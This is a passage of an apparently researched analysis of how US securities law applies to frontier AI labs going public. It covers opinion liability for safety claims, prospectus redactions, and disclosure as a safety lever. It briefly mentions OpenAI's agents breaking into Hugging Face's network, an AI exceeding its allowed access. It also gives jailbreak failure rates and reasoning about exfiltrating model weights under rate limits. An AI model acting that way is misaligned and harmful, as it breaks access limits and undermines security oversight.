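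All 15 suits in the first half of 2026 included claims under Section 10(b), the provision behind Rule 10b-5. These claims are harder to prove than Section 11 claims because plaintiffs must show intent or recklessness. Only one suit also included a Section 11 claim, the kind that share buyers would bring against a newly listed lab.

The AI suits were 13% of the filings but accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the market value that the sued companies lost when the disputed news came out. The $385 billion includes price drops unrelated to the alleged misstatements, so it greatly overstates what investors could win.

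The evidence on the outcomes of AI suits is thin and contradictory. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that judges had dismissed 57% of the AI suits filed in 2023, against 46% of other suits. But there were only seven AI suits that year, and one fewer dismissal would have lowered the AI rate to 43%, below that of the other suits. An analysis of nine rulings in Law360 (2025) found AI suits no more likely than average to survive a motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* instead argues that AI suits settle more often and that judges dismiss them less often. Most of the AI suits filed since 2023 still await a ruling.

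Accounts from former employees can help a lawsuit over overstated AI claims survive. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* describes a Connecticut case in which former employees said that a company's AI health platform had never existed, and the judge let the suit proceed.

### Why a frontier lab's claims are harder to test

An investigator could settle most of these cases by checking whether people in Manila typed in the orders, for example, or whether a waitlist had names on it. Nobody seriously doubts that Claude or ChatGPT exists and is run by software, so a lab is more likely to exaggerate in its forecasts, test scores or statements about safety.

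If a lab predicts that its models will do the work of human researchers by 2028, nobody can refute the prediction before then, and a missed date would not show that the lab had lied. The GenesisAI case suggests that a regulator could instead challenge the basis a company had for a forecast when it made it. GenesisAI predicted large revenue while its marketplace was still in testing. A lab with billions of dollars in sales has a much better basis for forecasting revenue, but not necessarily for forecasting a capability that nobody has built.

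A benchmark score (a model's result on a standard set of test problems) can be accurate but misleading. For example, a model that solves a typical problem 60% of the time would score about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) if the lab gave it five independent attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved when any attempt worked. Presto's "non-intervention" rate misled investors in a similar way, because they did not know what the company was counting. A lab could avoid that charge by printing the number of attempts next to the score.

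Safety claims are harder to verify because safety has no agreed unit of measurement. Courts would probably treat "we take safety seriously" as puffery, and "our models are safe" is often an opinion.

The SEC's stated interest has shifted towards companies' finances. On 30 October, four days after Anthropic filed publicly, SEC enforcement director David Woodcock told Reuters that the agency was watching what AI companies disclose. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) suggests that companies explain, for example, any deal in which a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that then buys its chips. Investigators can check such deals against contracts and bank records, which they cannot do with safety claims.

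### When "we believe" can mislead

A lab's lawyers will want to phrase its safety claims as beliefs. *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court case about a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were legal, governs such claims in a registration statement.

An investor can win by showing that the company did not hold the belief it stated, or that the statement contains a false fact. In the Court's example, a manufacturer says it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology that competitors lack. If competitors also have the technology, the statement is false even if the manufacturer sincerely holds the belief.

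Investors' remaining option is to challenge a sincere opinion that leaves out important facts about its basis. This option is the most useful against a lab. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead readers if it never consulted a lawyer. Investors must identify particular facts that the company left out, which Justice Elena Kagan called "no small task".

### A belief that the tests contradict

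Suppose a lab writes in its registration statement, "We believe our safeguards are adequate to prevent the use of our models to make biological weapons." The lab's unpublished standard is that hired testers should get a dangerous answer in no more than 1% of attempts. A month before the share sale, the testers get dangerous answers in 36 of 400 attempts, or 9%, and the head of safety tells the chief executive that the filters are not ready. Whether people who buy the shares have a claim depends on what else happened.

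| Further fact | Could buyers sue over the sentence? |
|---|---|
| The chief executive replied that she agreed, but the sale needed the sentence | Yes, because the company's leader did not believe it |
| The sentence went on "because they block 99% of such attempts" | Yes, because the true figure was 91% |
| She sincerely thought that monitoring of accounts would catch anyone who got through, but the prospectus did not mention the test | Probably, because readers would expect the belief to fit the lab's own latest results |
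| The prospectus gave the 9% figure and explained why she relied on monitoring | Probably not |
| Engineers improved the filters, and testers then succeeded in 3 of 400 attempts | Probably not, even if one tester still had doubts |

The third row shows the realistic danger, in which the company could be liable even though nobody lied. Directors and bankers would struggle to use the due-diligence defence if none of them had asked for the test results.

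Even in the last row, "adequate" is open to dispute. Three successes in 400 attempts is a rate of 0.75%, which meets the lab's standard. But at that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. "Adequate" is therefore true if it means that the filters met the lab's standard, but doubtful if it means that they would stop a patient attacker. The lab could remove most of the ambiguity by stating the standard. Anthropic calls its safeguards "incomplete", which is much easier to defend than "adequate".

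### The charge of "doom marketing"

Some critics instead accuse labs of exaggerating the danger of AI to make their products sound powerful. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic published a blog post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development if others agreed to it. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company, then valued at $965 billion, of "doom marketing".

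This suspicion is reasonable, because a vague warning can imply a boast that the company would have to support if it stated it directly. Talk of catastrophe may encourage governments to write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. It can also draw attention away from harms that have already happened, such as the sexualised images that people made with Grok.

Defenders answer that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Jacob Coxon gave his as he left Anthropic and the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's models possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon, but his agreement is weaker evidence because he still works for Anthropic.

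That reply is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to choose to work on it. A company's marketing staff could also make use of a fear that its researchers sincerely feel. But SpaceX had as much reason as Anthropic to make its AI sound powerful and still left the catastrophe out of its risk factors, which is some evidence against the marketing theory.

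### Could a company be liable for exaggerating a danger?

Section 11 makes no exception for a false statement that makes the company look worse. If Anthropic's tests had found none of the weapons-related abilities that it says its models "have demonstrated", its statement would be a false claim about an existing product, like Presto's. Buyers could say they paid more because they took the warning as evidence of what the models could do. If the truth came out and the shares fell, they could seek damages for the fall. California's law against false statements about catastrophic risk might also apply.

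A general warning that AI could threaten humanity is much safer for the company. It is an opinion about the future, so under *Omnicare* someone who bought shares would need evidence that the company did not believe the warning or had omitted, for example, its own research finding the danger negligible. The company would also argue that a reasonable investor would treat the warning as a reason to pay less for the shares.

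If that argument is right, an exaggerated danger hurts existing shareholders who are frightened into selling, not buyers, who get the shares cheaply. Sellers cannot sue under Section 11, which protects only buyers, but they can sue under Rule 10b-5, as the sellers in *Basic v. Levinson* did. They would have to prove that the company exaggerated deliberately or recklessly, and an executive who had been giving the same warning for years could answer that he believed it.

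## What a lab may keep out of its prospectus

A lab could be sued for understating or exaggerating a danger, so it may prefer to say as little about it as possible. Securities law gives it four formal ways to withhold information: submitting a draft confidentially, redacting contracts, getting a confidentiality order from the SEC, and invoking a rule on classified information. But most of what a lab knows about its models' dangers is in internal test reports, which it doesn't have to file.

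### The confidential draft

In 2012, Congress let smaller "emerging growth" companies submit draft registration statements for private review. SEC staff later opened the process to all companies and widened it again in March 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Expands Nonpublic Review Process* (2025).

This secrecy ends if the company goes ahead with its IPO. According to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), it must publicly file its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it pitches the shares to large investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so it could not begin its roadshow before 10 November. Nobody has to sign a draft, and Section 11 applies only to the statement that takes effect. A lab could therefore show SEC staff a blunt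 warning in a draft and soften it later, but readers could then compare the versions. A company that abandons its IPO never has to publish the drafts.

Larger companies get weaker protection for their drafts. The statute that keeps drafts confidential covers only emerging growth companies, and Anthropic did not check the box for that status on the cover of its S-1. Other companies must request confidentiality under a separate SEC rule. SEC staff also warn that a public statement about the offering may affect whether the agency can refuse a freedom-of-information request for the draft. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such statements.

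Confidential drafts can also leak, and their figures can differ from those in the public filing. Four weeks before Anthropic's public filing, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reported from a confidential draft that the company had committed to spend $31.4 billion with Microsoft. The figure in the public filing was $44.9 billion, or $13.5 billion higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

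### Redacted contracts and confidentiality orders

A company must attach its important contracts to the registration statement as exhibits. Under Item 601 of Regulation S-K, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), these include material contracts outside the company's ordinary business, ordinary contracts on which the business substantially depends, and, unless they are immaterial, ordinary contracts with shareholders named in the filing. A lab buys computing power as part of its ordinary business, but it cannot train models without that power. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and holds roughly 9% of the company, so Anthropic probably had to file its main contract with Amazon.

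Item 601(b)(10) lets a company redact a contract term if the information is not material and the company customarily and actually treats it as private. The company marks each redaction with brackets and prints a notice on the first page. It does not need approval beforehand. SEC staff may ask for the full contract and the company's reasons for the redactions, and can require the company to restore a term if the reasons are inadequate.

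Until 2020 the company also had to show that disclosure would probably cause it competitive harm. Cooley PubCo (2020) explains that the SEC dropped that condition after the Supreme Court decided in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that business information can be confidential under the freedom-of-information law even if disclosing it is unlikely to cause competitive harm. A lab may therefore redact a term whose disclosure would only embarrass it, as long as the term is private and immaterial.

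Suppose a lab agrees to buy at least $30 billion of computing power over six years at $2.50 per chip-hour, and the supplier may cancel if the lab halts training for more than 90 days. The lab could probably redact the hourly price, because investors would still know the total, but it could not redact the cancellation right, because the lab could lose its computing power if it paused training for safety reasons for that long.

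Under an older procedure, Rule 406, SEC staff review every application to redact information before granting confidentiality, according to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019). The company sends them the full contract, identifies the legal exemption it relies on, justifies how long the information should stay secret, and explains why investors do not need it. Most companies now make redactions themselves under Item 601, but some documents still need an application, such as the Schedule 13D that certain large shareholders file about their stakes. Under either procedure, a company may not omit material information from an exhibit, even information it has always kept secret.

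### Classified information

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* (Rule 171) forbids a company to include information that the government has classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The company must show the relevant documents to the appropriate department before filing them. The department then states in writing that the information is classified or that its status is undecided. The company may rely on that statement, and the SEC does not decide whether the secrecy is justified.

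Unlike the redaction rules, Rule 171 has no exception for material facts. If a classified contract brought in a fifth of a lab's revenue, the lab might have to leave out details that investors would want. The Securities Act protects a company that follows an SEC rule in good faith, so investors would struggle to sue over the omission.

### The facts a lab cannot withhold

Redacting an exhibit does not excuse a misleading prospectus. When the SEC relaxed its redaction rules in 2019, it wrote that the new rules did not "change the fundamental disclosure obligations a registrant owes its shareholders" (quoted by the law firm Skadden, 2020). Rule 408 requires a company to add any further material information needed to keep its required statements from misleading (Code of Federal Regulations, *Additional information*). A lab that describes its safeguards in the prospectus therefore cannot leave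 out a failure that would change how a reader understands that description, even if it has good reason to keep the technical details secret.

Rule 408 does not require a company to disclose everything material it knows. A lab can avoid triggering the rule by writing less about its safeguards, as SpaceX did with Grok, but Item 105 might still require the lab to disclose more.

### Four things a lab would want to keep secret

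Labs already publish a great deal about dangerous abilities in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Investors need to know how large the danger from each ability is, and a lab can tell them without explaining how to exploit the ability.

| Subject | What a filing could safely include | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | How much the model helped, compared with ordinary internet access | The tasks, the answers and the steps where it helped most |
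| Weak safeguards | The share of attacks that got through, the lab's own limit and the test date | The wording that worked and any flaw not yet repaired |
| Security of model weights | Which kinds of attacker the controls should stop and which they may not | Network limits, locations and the names of people with access |
| Government contracts | Revenue, cancellation rights and limits on use | Anything an agency has classified |

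Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) described a trial in which people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. A prospectus could include that figure because it is already public. Anthropic also disclosed that a US nuclear security agency tests its models for nuclear risks and that the results are not published, so investors can't learn whether the models passed.

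Labs publish failure rates for safeguards too. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that a new set of filters had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker can use a failure rate to estimate how many attempts a success will take, about 23 at 4.4% if each attempt is independent, but can't learn from it which prompts work. An unrepaired flaw is harder to disclose, because even naming the affected subject may show attackers where to look. If the flaw is so serious that omitting it would make the prospectus misleading, the lab's safest course is to repair it before selling shares.

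The weights need the most secrecy, because a thief could use the model without most of the developer's controls. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said publicly that it used more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave its network. It did not need to publish the limit itself, which would help a thief work out how long to stay hidden. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 20 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours. The SEC accepts this reasoning for hacks of listed companies. The companies must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but may leave out technical details that would hamper their response.

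System cards contain little about government contracts, so defence companies are a better comparison. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics programme without revealing what it was building. An AI lab could likewise report its government revenue, and the government's right to cancel, without describing the work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have been hard to leave out, because both sides argued it in public.

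When a lab has published a test result on its website but leaves it out of its prospectus, the reason is more likely to be liability than the risk of helping attackers. A system card is not part of the registration statement, so Section 11 covers an error in a test result only if the lab repeats the result in the prospectus.

### What Anthropic left out about computing power

Press coverage of Anthropic's compute deals concerned the text of the prospectus, not the contracts attached as exhibits, so it does not establish which terms the company redacted in those contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reported that a total for committed spending was "redacted", but it may have been left blank. First public filings often have blanks, and Anthropic's also lacked a share price and the number of shares. By the IPO, the press had reported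 a total of $895.4 billion.

Some people also accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the October filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the accusation because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. He expected the next amendment to include the results, and it did.

Anthropic disclosed the main financial terms of its largest deals. It must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to the draft Reuters saw, it also has about $161.2 billion of largely non-cancellable equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom, but it can cancel most of an xAI agreement worth up to $84.5 billion with 90 days' notice. Investors can use these terms to work out how much Anthropic would still owe if a safety problem halted its sales.

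The company gave much less detail about how it uses the computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it did not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, or what share of its capacity comes from each type of chip. Tom's Hardware still calculated from the accounts that serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. A competitor could do the same, so withholding the exact split may protect Anthropic less than it appears to.

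Business partners can disclose terms that a lab does not. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity (Anthropic, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Broadcom put the figure at about 3.5 gigawatts and disclosed that Anthropic's use of it depended on the lab's "continued commercial success". Anthropic was still private, but Broadcom was listed and had its own duties to shareholders.

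### When the SEC's letters on Anthropic will appear

SEC staff may have asked Anthropic about any of these gaps in their comment letters. The SEC must wait 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect before it publishes the letters. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November 2026, so, allowing for Thanksgiving, the 20th business day is 17 December. The SEC released its letters on SpaceX about as early as the rule allowed.

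The letters may also be incomplete. The SEC asks companies to mark anything in their replies that they want to keep confidential, so that staff do not repeat it in their comments. If the staff asked how often Anthropic's safeguards fail, the public might see the question without the company's answer.

### Whether secrecy protects investors

Shareholders have good reason to want some secrecy. If a prospectus taught someone how to get past a lab's filters, the resulting attack could ruin them. Few investors could use the technical details, but attackers, rival labs and foreign intelligence services could. Even a bare failure rate might lead attackers to choose the lab that published the worst number, which would hurt the most honest company.

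Secrecy can also hide the facts that matter most to the share price. Two labs could both describe their safeguards as "incomplete" even if one stops 99% of attacks and the other stops 60%. Under Item 601, the company is the first to decide whether a redacted term is material, although it may gain from deciding that it isn't. SEC staff can check only what they ask to see. The agency describes its reviewers as specialists in industries, accounting and disclosure, so they may be poorly placed to judge whether a weakness in an AI model matters.

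Labs have a strong case for keeping prompts, unrepaired flaws and network settings secret, but a weak one for failure rates, staff disagreements and cancellation rights. They have already published some failure rates in system cards without explaining how to reproduce the attacks. There is no similar evidence that they can safely disclose how they secure model weights, the subject on which they publish the least. An investor therefore cannot tell whether a lab that writes little about weight security is protecting strong defences or hiding weak ones.

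## Using securities disclosure law to make AI safer

A listed company has to tell the public far more than a private one or risk being sued, and some researchers and campaigners want to use that pressure to make AI safer. But labs can legally keep much of what they know about their models' dangers out of a prospectus.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal. It would have the SEC add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, require companies to report each year on how they manage AI, and keep prosecuting false claims. It would also push large private labs into public reporting by limiting how much a company can raise privately, for example to $1 billion over its lifetime. Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* also proposes that a company's size trigger disclosure, and argues that protecting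 investors from bad bets is only a side benefit. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), from the University of Washington law journal WJLTA, argues that US oversight of labs has been split between state privacy laws and consumer protection, and that registering shares brings labs before a single regulator.

### Share prices, bankers and lawsuits

If investors think a lab is dangerous, they should pay less for its shares, which makes it more expensive for the lab to raise money. If its IPO price had been 10% lower, Anthropic would have had to sell about 109 million more shares to raise the same amount. Founders who hold most of the votes can ignore shareholder resolutions, but they cannot force investors to buy new shares. Anthropic's spending commitments are so large that it may well need to sell more shares.

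Share prices can also discourage a lab from acting safely. AI shares fell after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which suggests that investors were more worried about lost sales than about accidents. Since extinction would destroy every investment, investors can at best penalise a lab for smaller disasters.

Banks and directors also have a reason to care about safety, because they can be held liable for misleading statements in the offering documents. According to The State of AI, Anthropic's officers and directors had to sign a registration statement for an offering that four of the world's largest banks would underwrite. Any of them who wants to use the due-diligence defence against such a claim has to look at safety records before the sale. But a bank that finds a weak safeguard can protect itself by making the lab disclose the weakness, whether or not the lab repairs it. Banks also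 don't underwrite annual reports, so they have no such reason to check again until the lab next sells shares.

Liability for false statements has the same limit, since a lab can avoid it by being accurate or vague without being any safer. It probably helps indirectly, because a chief executive who has to sign a statement about biological weapons has a reason to ask what the tests found, and may delay the model if the results are worrying.

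### The complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements

In June 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any reward for doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a follow-up letter of 1 July that asked the SEC's chair to enforce the agency's rules against such terms.

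Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had obtained the letter, wrote to Sam Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures. The whistleblowers' lawyer said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency was investigating (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). OpenAI had already told former staff in May that it would not enforce the clauses that barred them from criticising it.

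The SEC applies this rule to private companies too. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower awards. A whistleblower whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. A BP employee whose tip about the company's internal estimates of the oil leak had led to the $525 million penalty could have received between $52.5 million and $157.5 million.

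An engineer at a lab can earn such an award only by exposing a breach of securities law. If the lab has told investors that its safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the engineer knows the figure is 60%, the SEC has a case. But an engineer who knows of a far worse danger may have nothing the SEC can act on if the lab has said nothing misleading.

### What earlier disclosure rules achieved

The best evidence that disclosure can make an industry safer comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mine owners to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although a federal agency already published them. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines and estimated that the rule cut injuries by about 13% and made the mines slightly less productive. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites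 the fall in injuries as a reason to publish AI failures.

Federal inspectors had recorded those violations, whereas an AI lab would report its own failures. The lab that looked hardest for failures would therefore have the worst record.

Another rule under the same Act had much less encouraging results. It required companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups were funding themselves from mines. The SEC expected initial compliance to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion. In 2014, the first year, 1,321 companies reported. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 67% of them could not tell whether their minerals came from the region. Ten years later, it had found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence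 in eastern Congo.

The US conflict minerals disclosure rule may have increased violence in Congo. Nik Stoop and colleagues (2018) estimated that, in districts with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more common and looting 51% more common. One explanation is that buyers avoided the region's minerals, and armed groups moved to gold, which is easier to smuggle. The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of a mining ban that Congo's government imposed around the same time. A lab could similarly respond to a disclosure rule by running fewer of the tests whose failures it would have to publish.

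Strauss and colleagues model their proposal on the SEC's 2023 rule on reporting material hacks. They write that the rule "seems to have worked", because reports have become quicker and easier to compare. A review by the law firm Paul Hastings partly supports this. It found that companies disclosed about 60% more incidents after the rule took effect, but fewer than one in ten disclosures described the material impact.

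That rule covers attacks on a company's own systems. If a listed lab's agents broke into someone else's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim might have to file a report while the lab might not. Strauss and colleagues' new item would only partly close this gap, because it applies when an AI failure has a meaningful effect on the company's own operations, customers or finances. A lab with over $100 billion in cash could argue that a break-in that cost it nothing did not qualify.

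A study of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025 found that companies mostly announced deals and results and rarely mentioned safety. Two-thirds of the filings were positive in tone.

The SEC's climate rule never took effect, so it provides evidence only about the politics of such rules. The agency received more than 24,000 comment letters on its 2022 proposal and adopted a weaker version in March 2024 by three votes to two. It suspended the rule 29 days later because of lawsuits, and under new leadership it stopped defending the rule in court in March 2025. A study by Benedikt Downar and colleagues gives some evidence that such a rule could have worked. It found that British companies cut their emissions by roughly 8% after a 2013 law made them report the figures.

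Critics of new mandates expect them to produce more boilerplate, as happened with cybersecurity. Before 2011, companies that warned of cyber risk were more likely to suffer a breach later. SEC guidance that year led companies to warn regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened, as Allmendinger and colleagues recount. The mining rule may have done better because a requirement to report a count is harder to satisfy with stock phrases than a requirement to describe risk.

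### Harm to people who own no shares

The Securities Act protects people who buy shares, and most victims of an AI disaster would own none. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic's prospectus counts each harm only as a possible cost to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. Anthropic would have to say in it, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including some he could not find in the prospectus, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on an algorithm.

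He would build on the public-benefit report that Anthropic must already give its shareholders. But Delaware law does not require the company to publish that report, and outsiders cannot sue over it. SpaceX does not have to write one. Unless a new law made companies liable for the second document, they could fill it with descriptions of their good works.

Defenders of the present rule reply that harm to outsiders leads to fines, lawsuits and lost customers for the company, so investors will hear about it anyway. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by checking whether the companies responsible for 1,901 AI incidents since 2016 had disclosed the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in their next report. In half the cases the companies had not. They had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

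The reply is stronger for catastrophic misuse. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the risks companies disclosed most often, perhaps because identifiable victims can sue. The result is still generous to the companies because a single general sentence counted as disclosure, and language models did most of the classification. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues favour making companies disclose harm to outsiders even when it costs investors nothing. They also suggest fining companies for such harm, which would make it material under the existing rule.

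### Where the SEC stands

The SEC's current leaders reject most of this. On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The vote was 14 to 2, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. The committee did not recommend any disclosures about mass-casualty misuse or loss of control.

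SEC chair Paul Atkins urged the Commission to "resist the temptation" to write rules for every new thing that affects a business, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same day, he said existing rules require companies to report on AI when it is material, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

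In January 2026, SEC Chair Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K to remove immaterial disclosure (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). A month later he criticised mandates that pressure companies into changing how they operate, which he and a senior official called "regulation by shaming", according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). Most proposals to make AI safer through disclosure depend on that kind of pressure.

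He has floated two ideas for risk factors, according to Foley & Lardner. Companies could refer to a shared list of generic risks kept outside their reports, or the SEC could protect them from liability for leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that are likely to affect most companies. Either change could shorten the disclosures and make the dangers specific to a lab easier to find. The second might also let companies omit the effects of a major AI accident at another lab.

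Under the May 2026 proposal for newly listed companies, Anthropic could leave risk factors out of its annual reports until about 2031. It would probably keep some, since warnings help protect it from lawsuits over its forecasts. In September, the SEC also proposed scrapping the rule that requires companies to circulate shareholders' resolutions. According to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, no state requires this, so a lab's managers could decide whether other shareholders saw a resolution on safety. The law firm A&O Shearman expects some final rules in early 2027 and doubts that all of them will outlast the current administration.

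The SEC has also made it easier for companies to keep shareholders out of court. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped a mandatory arbitration clause from its IPO after SEC staff objected. In September 2025 the Commission announced that such clauses would no longer affect whether it declares a registration statement effective, and SpaceX used one the following June. These clauses weaken the threat of large group claims and, because arbitration is usually private, hide evidence that a trial would make public. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and lawyers generally read a 2025 change to that state's law as ruling out such clauses, so the two might have to reincorporate elsewhere to adopt one.

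### How safety laws and securities law work together

California, New York and the EU have laws that directly address catastrophic risk from AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It sets stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike securities law, SB 53 applies whether or not a lab sells shares to the public.

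| Law | What the developer publishes | Incident reports | Who receives them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Within 72 hours | State regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
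| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Some documents, mostly in summary | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Material risks to investors | Material hacks of its own systems, within four business days | Everyone | Investors' losses, plus SEC penalties |

The American safety laws impose more relevant duties than securities law does, but their penalties are tiny. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Securities law doesn't require a lab to be safe, but damages under it can reach billions of dollars. A listed lab could therefore pay much more for a false safety statement in a shareholders' suit than under the law that required the statement.

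Suppose a lab writes in its California framework that it tests every model for weapons-related abilities before anyone uses it, and repeats this claim in its annual report. In March it skips the tests for one model, which then helps an attacker, and the lab reports the incident to the state. In May it repeats the claim to investors. The framework shows that the lab knew the danger was important, and the incident report shows that it knew by March that the claim was untrue. Together, the two documents would be strong evidence of the intent or recklessness that a Rule 10b-5 claim requires.

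A prospectus can also serve as evidence in enforcing AI safety law. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a lab claimed in its safety framework that its tests were reliable but told investors that they were becoming less reliable, the state's attorney general could cite the prospectus as evidence against the lab. Anthropic tells its investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

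Shareholders may struggle to obtain the incident report, however. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. In a Rule 10b-5 suit, the 1995 litigation reform act generally stops plaintiffs from demanding a company's documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so they need some evidence of the lie before they can request the report that would best prove it. The SEC can subpoena the report without waiting for a lawsuit, and an employee who told the agency where to look could qualify for a whistleblower award.
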